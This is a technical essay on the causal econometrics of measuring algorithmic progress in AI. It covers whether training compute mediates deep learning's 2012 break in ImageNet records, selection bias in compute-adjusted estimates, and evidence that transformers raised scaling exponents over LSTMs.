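If the hardware explanation is right, hardware contributed more than the 0.14 that adjustment removes, because without cheap processors researchers would not have adopted deep learning and the remaining 0.16 would have disappeared too. If datasets were the cause, the analyst also has to control for data. All three explanations can be partly true at once.

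### Total effect and effect at fixed compute

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains how to decide which variables belong in a regression, using diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A good control blocks misleading links between the cause under study and the outcome, such as those created by a third factor that affects both. A mediator is a variable through which the cause has its effect. Controlling for a mediator blocks part of the effect the analyst wants to measure, which Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias.

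If deep learning attracted compute, compute is a mediator. Deep learning's total effect is then

total effect = effect at fixed compute + e × (extra compute that deep learning attracted)

where e is the compute elasticity. In the invented example, compute grew by an extra 0.4 tenfold increases a year after 2012. If deep learning attracted all of it, the total effect is 0.16 + 0.355 × 0.4 = 0.30. If it attracted half, the total effect is 0.23, and if it attracted none, 0.16. The adjusted and raw breaks therefore give a lower and an upper limit for the total effect, provided that compute helps, deep learning did not reduce its use, and nothing else changed in 2012.

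The effect at fixed compute, which Cinelli and colleagues call the controlled direct effect, is the right quantity for asking whether deep learning was a better method or only used more compute. An investor deciding in 2012 whether to fund deep learning research would have cared more about the total effect.

Analysts measure compute with error, so in practice the adjusted estimate may match neither the total effect of deep learning nor its direct effect. Controlling for an imperfect measure of compute removes only part of the effect that passes through compute. Suppose true compute has a correlation of 0.9 with measured compute and 0.7 with deep learning. The formula that Cinelli and colleagues give for this case implies that about 32% of the effect through compute stays in the adjusted estimate.

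### When something unobserved drives both compute and records

Controlling for compute also biases the estimated effect of deep learning if an unobserved factor, such as engineering skill, raises both a laboratory's compute and its scores. The raw comparison doesn't have this bias as long as skill is unrelated to the choice of method.

The birth-weight paradox, one of Cinelli and colleagues' examples, shows why. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. A non-smoker's small baby is small for some other reason, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking, so the reversal does not mean that smoking protects small babies.

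Similarly, among systems that used equally large amounts of compute, one with an older method probably had some other reason for using so much. An unusually skilled laboratory may have built it, and that skill would also have raised the system's score. Comparing systems at equal compute then makes older methods look better than they are.

The bias can be large. Suppose deep learning helps the record only by attracting compute, so its effect at fixed compute is zero. With every variable measured in standard deviations, Cinelli and colleagues' formula for the adjusted estimate is

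adjusted estimate = −(a × b × c) / (1 − a²)

Here a is the effect of deep learning on compute, b is the effect of skill on compute, and c is the direct effect of skill on the record. If a is 0.7 and b and c are both 0.5, the estimate of deep learning's effect after adjusting for compute is −0.34, so deep learning appears to make the record worse. If compute raises the record by 0.5, deep learning's true total effect is +0.35.

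### Graphics processors came before the investment

Demand from deep learning did not create the hardware that AlexNet's team used. Nvidia developed graphics processors for video games, and Understanding AI reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not specifically thinking about neural networks when Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

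Thompson and colleagues describe the move to graphics processors as the apparent turning point for deep learning. They report that it made training 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. The 5-to-15-fold figure comes from *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009), where it applies to sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a combination of a few learned patterns. For the building blocks of deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network, the same paper reports training 12 to 72 times faster than on a dual-core processor. The 35-fold figure comes from a 2017 Nvidia guide, so it may not describe 2012 hardware well.

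The speed-ups let small groups train much larger networks. Raina and colleagues list then-recent deep belief networks with 1.6 to 3.8 million weights. With one graphics card, they cut the training time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day.

A rough calculation suggests how much this mattered in 2012. With Erdil and Besiroglu's elasticity, a 35-fold cut in compute lowers accuracy by 0.154 × ln 35 = 0.55 log odds. That would raise AlexNet's top-5 error from 16.4% to about 25%, almost the same as the 2011 winner's 25.8%. The interval around the elasticity gives errors from 20% to 31%, and the elasticity was estimated from top-1 rather than top-5 accuracy. Still, the same design trained for the same time on ordinary processors might not have beaten the older methods by much, if at all.

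*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also says that GPU memory and the time the team was willing to wait for training were the main limits on AlexNet's size. The team's experiments suggested that faster processors and larger datasets alone would improve the results. This supports the hardware and dataset explanations for the 2012 jump and makes compute a reasonable control. But the team chose to train a large network because it expected neural networks to benefit from size, so compute was not completely independent of the method.

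Large investments in deep learning began slightly before AlexNet's win. At Google, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a nine-layer network for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*). Large networks were therefore possible without graphics processors for those who could afford a thousand machines.

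The main surge came later. Within months of the contest, according to Understanding AI, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed, and Nvidia's processors became the standard for training neural networks. Before the move to graphics processors, Thompson and colleagues found, the compute used by neural networks had grown roughly in line with hardware performance, so training costs stayed fairly stable. Afterwards, much of the growth came from running more machines for longer:

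| System | Year | Processors | Training time | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 | 5–6 days | 10–12 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 2017 | 8 | more than 10 days | more than 80 |
| NoisyStudent | 2019 | about 1,000 | 6 days | about 6,000 |

Processor time rose roughly 500-fold in seven years, on top of any improvement in the processors. The switch to graphics processors cannot explain this growth, because AlexNet already used them. The investment explanation fits much better, so compute is at least partly a mediator of the slope change after 2012.

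### Whitfill's objection to compute-adjusted studies

Controlling for compute may also bias the estimate, even when the analyst wants the effect at fixed compute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, for example in small experiments. Because analysts observe compute but cannot fully observe the quality of the algorithms, a regression may attribute too much or too little of the gains to compute.

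His target is the study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which assumed that all developers in a given year had equally good algorithms. Whitfill simplifies its model to one input, the amount of training data D, and adds a term q for how much better a developer's algorithms are than the trend for that date:

ln(loss) = constant − β·ln D − m·year − β·q

The coefficient β is the effect of data, and m is the yearly effect of better algorithms. The ratio m/β is the rate of algorithmic progress, expressed as the growth in data that would have the same effect.

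Let k be the slope of hidden quality q on ln D, after removing the time trend from both. If k is positive, developers with unusually large datasets also have unusually good algorithms. Leaving q out of the regression then changes the other coefficients in large samples:

estimated β = β·(1 + k)

estimated m = m − β·k·s

where s is the yearly growth of ln D. A positive k makes data look too valuable and leaves too little progress for the time trend. Dividing the second line by the first and subtracting the true rate r = m/β gives the bias:

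bias in the rate of progress = −(r + s) × k / (1 + k)

Whitfill's theorem follows from this formula. If datasets have been growing, data and better algorithms both improve performance, and k is above −1, the bias has the opposite sign to k. The study therefore understates progress when better algorithms tend to be used with more data and overstates it when they tend to be used with less.

Whitfill estimated the size of the bias by running simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates from the study. He set true progress at 45% a year, about half of the study's estimate, and varied the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size, with 1,000 simulations for each value. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and at 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously because they depend on how widely hidden quality varies,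 which he had to assume.

### Is progress overstated ninefold?

Whitfill also compares the study's β of about 0.04 with the value of about 0.37 found by experimenters who kept the algorithm fixed and varied the data. The rate of progress is m divided by β, so a β nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast.

He calls this a first-pass argument, because the two estimates could differ for many reasons besides selection. The study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Errors in measured dataset sizes would also push β towards zero.

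Whitfill's own formulas suggest that selection cannot explain the whole gap. Reducing β from 0.37 to 0.04 requires a k of about −0.89, which means that a developer with 1% more data than normal for the date would typically have algorithms that were 0.89% less efficient. This is close to −1, where the theorem stops applying. Such strong selection would also inflate the time trend, and dividing by nine does not correct for that. His two simulated results imply that datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year. At that pace, correcting both coefficients makes the estimated rate of progress negative, meaning that algorithms would have needed roughly twice as much data every year to do equally well. That is hard to believe, so much of the gap in β probably has other causes.

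The objection is still serious. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the language-model study, calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The article still says progress of several-fold a year is likely, partly because different approaches all give fast rates. But nearly all those estimates come from comparing existing models, so they could share a bias.

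### What the bias does to a post-2012 term

The argument carries over to the adjusted break test. Let k now be the slope of hidden quality, in log odds, on log₁₀ compute, after removing a separate straight line from each for the years before and after 2012. Let g be the increase in the yearly growth of log₁₀ compute after 2012. Then

estimated elasticity = e + k

estimated slope change = d − k·g

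where d is the true slope change at fixed compute. The reasoning is the same as for Whitfill's time trend. If the regression gives compute too much credit, it subtracts too much from the period in which compute grew faster. The level shift changes in the same way, by −k times any jump in log compute in 2012.

In the invented example, g is 0.4. If the true elasticity is 0.355, the true slope change is 0.16, and the estimates depend on k as follows.

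| Slope of hidden quality on compute, k | Estimated elasticity | Estimated slope change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| −0.36 | 0 | 0.30 |

A positive k can hide a real break, and a negative k can make the adjustment seem unnecessary. If compute growth had not sped up, g would be zero and hidden quality would not bias the slope change.

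There are arguments for both a positive and a negative k. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that better algorithms make large training runs more worthwhile because each run produces a better model. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold in the deep learning era, while algorithms were improving rapidly. This suggests a positive k, but the evidence is about growth over time, and k depends on the differences between systems that remain after removing the trends.

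Developers with better algorithms may instead use less compute. According to Epoch AI, the V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat comparable models with about a tenth of their compute. This could be common because, as Whitfill argues, a developer that only wants to release the leading model has less need to scale up if its algorithms are already better.

Using only record-holders also lowers k. To set a record, a system must beat every earlier result, and a system with modest compute can do that only if its design is unusually good. Low compute and good design are therefore correlated among record-holders, even if they are unrelated among all systems. Including systems that did not set records reduces this bias.

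### Hardware prices and lagged inputs

An analyst could control for the price of computing instead of the compute each system used. Deep learning's success affects how much compute developers buy, but it had little influence on processor prices before 2012. If cheaper hardware caused both the change of method and the growth in compute, the price of computing is a good control under Cinelli and colleagues' rules. The break that remained would include the effect of the compute that deep learning attracted, so it would be closer to deep learning's total effect.

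A steady fall in computing prices would not change the estimated break, because the trend term already absorbs it. To change the estimate, the price series would have to capture the switch to graphics processors, which made computing much cheaper for neural networks than for methods that ran poorly on those chips. After 2012, demand for deep learning began to influence which chips companies designed, so prices gradually stopped being independent of deep learning.

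The regression should include the price instead of compute. If the price affects the record only through compute, adding it as a second control magnifies any bias from hidden quality. Cinelli and colleagues' formula divides the bias by 1 − z², where z is the correlation between the price and compute, so a correlation of 0.7 in either direction would almost double the bias.

Using lagged inputs, such as last year's compute, rules out only immediate feedback, because this year's record cannot have caused last year's spending. A lag does not remove hidden quality that lasts from year to year. Compute can also still be a mediator, since deep learning's earlier successes may have increased last year's compute. For the ImageNet contest, a lag would also require a compute figure for 2009, before the contest began. Without that figure, only one record from before 2012 would be left.

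### Instruments and experiments

An instrument is something that changes compute but affects the record in no other way. With a valid instrument,

elasticity = change in the record caused by the instrument / change in log compute caused by the instrument

If hidden quality is unrelated to the instrument, it does not bias this ratio in large samples. A lottery for time on a large computer would be a nearly ideal instrument. The release of CUDA has the advantage that Nvidia did not develop it for neural networks, but it also let researchers try more designs, so it probably improved methods directly. It also reached everyone at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to separate from other changes of those years. Comparing methods that gained a lot from graphics processors with methods that gained little would help with the timing problem, but not with CUDA's direct effect on methods.

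Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu used changes in relative prices to study a related question, how easily AI companies can replace researchers with experimental compute, and that the findings were inconclusive.

Experiments avoid selection more directly, because the researchers decide which method gets how much compute. Training one design at several sizes gives the elasticity, and Ho, Denain and colleagues' comparison within each LLaMA generation comes close to this. Training old and new designs with equal compute gives the effect of the method at that scale. But experiments can't show how much companies would have spent on compute after 2012 without deep learning.

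| Remedy | What it could identify | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware prices | Deep learning's total effect, apart from cheaper hardware | Prices fall smoothly, and later respond to deep learning |
| Lagged compute | Whether compute sped up before the records did | Hidden quality persists from year to year |
| Instrument for compute | The elasticity, free of hidden quality | Few events change compute alone |
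| Experiments | The elasticity, or a method's effect at fixed compute | Cannot reproduce the investment that followed success |

Where none of these is available, Cinelli and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unobserved factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose an analyst of the invented series estimates an elasticity of 0.355 and a remaining slope change of 0.16. The true slope change would be zero only if k were about −0.4, which would mean that record-setting systems with a tenth of the usual compute for their date had designs good enough to multiply the odds of a right answer by about 1.5.

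## Did deep learning change how much each unit of compute buys?

The adjusted break test uses one compute elasticity for the whole period, so it assumes that a tenfold increase in compute improved the record by the same amount in 2010 as in 2015. Deep learning may have changed that amount. A new method can improve performance equally at every scale, or it can increase the gain from each extra unit of compute, which is a scale-dependent improvement. Researchers have measured the second kind of change in language models, where one type of neural network replaced another. For image recognition, the available elasticity estimates begin in 2012, so there is no earlier value to compare them with.

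### A steeper line instead of a higher one

Suppose an old method scores 0.6 + 0.1x in log odds, where x counts tenfold increases in compute, and a new method scores 0.3x.

| Compute, x | Old method | New method | Lead of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

A researcher who compared the two methods at x = 2 would reject the new one, but would adopt it with a thousand times as much compute.

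Suppose the record moves from the old method at x = 2 to the new method at x = 5, a gain of 0.7. The share of this gain credited to the new method depends on whether the change in method or the change in x is counted first.

| Order of the changes | Credit to method | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Switch method, then add compute | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Add compute, then switch method | 0.4 | 0.3 |

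Both rows describe the same gain correctly. They differ by 0.6 because each of the three tenfold increases in compute is worth 0.2 more with the new method, and that extra value requires both the new method and the added compute. Averaging the two rows, as in a Shapley value, would assign 0.1 to method and 0.6 to compute, but this is only a convention for dividing the part of the gain that depends on both.

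The compute-equivalent gain also becomes ambiguous. The old method would need x = 9, or 10,000 times as much compute, to match the new method's score at x = 5. But the new method can match the old method's score at x = 5 with about 21 times less compute. These factors would be equal if the two lines were parallel.

### Adding an interaction to the break test

To let the elasticity change in 2012, an analyst adds an interaction, the product of log compute and the post-2012 indicator:

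y = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − 2012) + e·log₁₀C + f·log₁₀N + h·D·log₁₀(C/C₀) + u

The elasticity is now e before 2012 and e + h afterwards. C₀ is a reference amount of compute, such as AlexNet's, and c is the jump in 2012 for a system that uses that amount. In the invented example, h is 0.2, and c is −0.2 if the reference is x = 2, 0 if it is x = 3, and 0.4 if it is x = 5. An estimate of the level shift therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the reference.

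Omitting the interaction makes the gain from a higher elasticity look like a change in slope. Suppose the elasticity rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in 2012, while other improvements in method continue at a steady pace. Compute grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year before 2012 and 0.6 afterwards, as in the earlier invented series. An analyst who applies one elasticity to both periods then finds a spurious slope change.

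| Elasticity applied to both periods | False slope change, log odds a year |
|---|---|
| 0.1, the old method's | 0.12 |
| 0.2, halfway between | 0.08 |
| 0.3, the new method's | 0.04 |

In each row, the method changed once, and growing compute kept adding to the new method's advantage. The analyst would wrongly conclude that better methods came faster after 2012. If compute had stopped growing, this part of the residual would have stopped growing too.

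The interaction is very hard to estimate from one benchmark's records. If the elasticity can differ between the periods, e depends only on the records from before 2012, and the ImageNet contest has only two, which is too few. After 2012, compute grew steadily, so the interaction is almost identical to the slope-change term and their effects are hard to separate. A better estimate would need many systems from each year with different amounts of compute, or experiments that scale up an old method. The experiment in which older object detectors nearly stopped improving with more data suggests a low elasticity before 2012, but it varied data instead of compute.

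There is also a theoretical reason to expect a rise. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), a framework for comparing how different learning systems improve with resources, cites work by Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan on networks that learn their own features during training, which kernel methods cannot do. Learning features made performance improve faster with compute on hard targets, meaning those outside the range of functions that the network's initial kernel can represent, but made little difference on targets that already suited the kernel. If this carries over to real benchmarks, deep learning raised the elasticity on some and hardly changed it on others, so a single h for all benchmarks would be wrong.

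### From LSTMs to transformers

The most detailed evidence of a changing elasticity comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues published in 2025 and later revised. They looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold fall in compute needs that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for language models.

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They varied parts of a small transformer, including its activation functions, its normalisation and the rule for adjusting its weights, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the older type of network, gives a factor of 21.7, but the changes together saved only a factor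 of 7.9. Even with generous estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and another network design, they reached only about 76-fold, nearly 300 times less than the figure they were trying to explain.

They then trained networks at many sizes to see whether the savings grew with scale. The older type was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that was a standard choice for language before transformers. For each type, they fitted the curve

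loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

where C is compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. A larger exponent α means that extra compute helps more.

| Network | Exponent α | Cut in removable loss from ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |
| Transformer with early components | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |

Almost all of the difference comes from the switch to transformers. The later refinements and the choice between two common training algorithms barely changed the exponent. At a removable loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a removable loss of 2.5, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much.

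The second scale-dependent change is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The 2020 Kaplan recipe, named after its first author, put most additional compute into larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla recipe increases model size and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of the Chinchilla recipe from published formulas, not experiments. The benefit is large only at large scales.

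Extending these results to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives the following savings:

| Change | Compute saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the Kaplan recipe | 352-fold |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

Because the savings multiply, their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the switch to transformers alone accounts for 72%. The reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the original 22,000-fold estimate.

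A single change in the scaling exponent can look like years of steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of transformers with the same design but increasing compute. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but shows no yearly progress relative to slightly simpler transformers because its advantage over them stays at a factor of 2. The "rate of algorithmic progress" in studies that begin in 2012 may likewise depend on which old design they use as a reference.

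Scale-dependence also means that systems with more compute benefit more. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a higher exponent acts like a multiplier on compute that grows with the amount used. Systems with unusually large compute often set benchmark records, so progress in those records could speed up much more than progress at ordinary laboratories.

### How far the results extend

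The measured exponents are precise, but the 88% depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million weights and trained on 40 tokens per weight. By the usual formula of six operations per weight per token, training it took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 figure therefore requires the fitted curves to hold for models trained with 65,000 times as much compute.

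Small errors in the exponents become large over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations at its measured value. The total saving then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the saving, so that finding is more certain than the size of the total.

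Uneven tuning is another weakness of the comparison. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might raise the LSTM's exponent and shrink the gap. At 2017 compute levels, though, the fitted curves give transformers about a 77-fold advantage, only slightly above the earlier estimates that Gundlach and colleagues cite for that scale.

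Earlier research is divided. Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies in which exponents hardly changed between designs, and a speech recognition study in which transformers again had a steeper curve than LSTMs. *Coupled Scaling* also reports that the ranking of language-model designs can change as the models grow.

The main limitation of these experiments as evidence about the 2012 break is that LSTMs and transformers are both neural networks trained by backpropagation. The experiments show that replacing one network with another can increase the performance gained from each unit of compute, but they do not measure what happened when networks replaced hand-designed features.

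### A test on 809 language models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested directly for a changing elasticity and did not find one. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They converted the scores to log odds and regressed them on log compute, with separate constants for each developer and each of three periods. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 0.79 log odds.

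They then added an interaction between period and log compute, the same kind of term as h above.

| Release period | Estimated gain from ten times more compute | Change from first period | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to September 2023 | 0.64 | – | – |
| October 2023 to June 2024 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Both changes are positive but smaller than their standard errors. Mertens and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of a statistically meaningful shift.

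This is weak evidence that the elasticity stayed the same. The 95% interval for the last period runs from a fall of about 0.22 to a rise of about 0.54, which would nearly double the starting value of 0.64. The modern transformer's exponent is 39% higher than the LSTM's. A 39% rise in the elasticity would be 0.25, only 1.3 standard errors, so this test would usually fail to detect it even with 809 models.

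The test also covers a period when a comparable change of method was unlikely, because by late 2022 transformers were standard and the Chinchilla recipe was public. Its results and those of Gundlach and colleagues could therefore both be right, if the elasticity rose with the switch to transformers and then levelled off.

The elasticity may depend on scale as well as date. Among 122 models from major developers, Mertens and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.10 log odds per tenfold increase in compute for the half that used less compute and 0.47 for the half that used more. If returns flatten at large scales and newer models are larger, this could hide an improvement in how well new methods use compute.

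A change in slope too small to detect can still affect how much of the gain is credited to compute. The best model in the last period used about 5,000 times as much compute as the best in the first, or 3.7 tenfold increases. Mertens and colleagues credit this growth with 2.9 log odds, more than the whole gain of 2.5, because the other factors had a slightly negative combined effect. The same growth would be worth 2.4 log odds at the table's slope for the first period and 3.0 at its slope for the last. The difference of 0.6 is a joint effect, like the one in the invented example.

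Ho, Denain and colleagues warn that compute needs on their combined capability scale might fall faster at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²¹, but they had too few leading models at very different scales to test this. Their slopes for three generations of LLaMA models did not rise steadily either, and the newest generation had the lowest slope.

### Methods designed for growing compute

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues examine what scale-dependence does to the residual. The usual model is

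capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, so dividing capability by compute gives A. They contrast it with a deliberately extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose algorithm quality, A, stays at 10 while compute rises from 4 to 8. Capability rises from 16 to 64, so capability per unit of compute doubles from 4 to 8. An analyst using the usual model would report that algorithms had become twice as good, although they had not changed. If compute had stayed at 4, raising A from 10 to 100 would have had no effect on capability.

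Cunningham and colleagues regard the experiments on LSTMs and transformers as conclusive evidence that the usual model is wrong. They also offer another explanation for the pattern, which economists call directed technical change. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing. If compute had stayed scarce, they would have had no incentive to look for such methods and no way to confirm that they worked. They might instead have found better ways to use small training runs, as academic laboratories partly do today.

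The argument implies that the interaction coefficient h is partly an effect of compute. If cheaper graphics processors encouraged researchers to refine large networks, method alone would not explain a higher elasticity after 2012. A low elasticity before 2012 might also reflect the machines that engineers designed the older systems for, rather than a permanent limit of those systems. Researchers later adapted kernel methods to graphics processors with some success, which gives this view a little support.

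### Higher returns attract more compute

The elasticity can also affect how much compute laboratories buy. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, argue that deep learning made computing equipment more productive in research, which gives laboratories a reason to buy more of it.

They estimated an idea production function for 136 deep learning models in image classification and object detection, published between 2012 and 2021. The output is each model's improvement, in log odds, over the earlier models that researchers used as a baseline. The inputs are training compute and human capital, a measure of the research team's quality. To measure human capital, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers. The network compressed information about each paper's authors into one number and used that number to predict the paper's citations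 and the standing of its journal or conference.

| Data | Elasticity for compute | Elasticity for human capital |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 |
| Object detection | 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Both together | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 |

The compute elasticities in this table describe the size of an improvement, not the level of the record, so they are not estimates of e. Under the combined estimate, ten times as much compute makes a new model's improvement over its baseline 40% to 50% larger. Besiroglu and colleagues counted only the compute for final training runs, which probably makes the estimates somewhat too low.

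Under the cost-minimising rule that Douglas and Verstyuk used, these elasticities imply that laboratories should spend 29% to 44% of their research budgets on compute. In most fields of US science and engineering, equipment accounts for only 3% to 20% of research spending.

Besiroglu and colleagues put these numbers into a model of economic growth in which new ideas depend on capital, researchers and existing ideas. The long-run growth rate of ideas is

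growth of ideas = n·(β + γ) / (1 − β − θ)

where n is population growth and β, γ and θ are the elasticities for capital, researchers and existing ideas. With γ at 0.4 and θ at 0.5, values they use for illustration, raising β from 0.05 to 0.20 doubles the growth rate from n to 2n. The number of researchers cannot grow much faster than the population, but investment can increase the stock of capital. A higher β therefore leads to more ideas, faster economic growth and still more investment.

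The model supports the direction of the effect but not its size. With the same numbers, the long-run growth rate of capital rises only from 2n to 3n, or from 2% to 3% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. The training compute of milestone systems grew more than fourfold a year after 2010. The model also keeps research's share of all capital constant, so it leaves out the shift of money and processors into AI. Besiroglu and colleagues think their theory would predict the surge in training compute, but the change in spending shares is a more plausible explanation than the rise in long-run growth.

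If deep learning's higher returns attracted the additional compute, then compute mediates part of deep learning's effect on the record. In the invented example, the elasticity rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and compute's growth rate from 0.2 to 0.6, so compute's yearly contribution to the record rises from 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, an increase of 0.16. If compute growth would have sped up anyway, deep learning accounts for (0.3 − 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.12 of that increase, through the higher elasticity. If deep learning attracted all the additional compute, it accounts for the full 0.16.

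Besiroglu and colleagues cannot show that the elasticity rose in 2012, because they have no estimate for computer vision before that year. They compare deep learning with the rest of US research, and computer vision may already have depended on computers more than most sciences did. They also leave open whether the importance of capital has changed within the deep learning period. A direct test would train a hand-designed system from 2010 and a network from 2012 on the same images, each with several amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues made a similar comparison between LSTMs and transformers.
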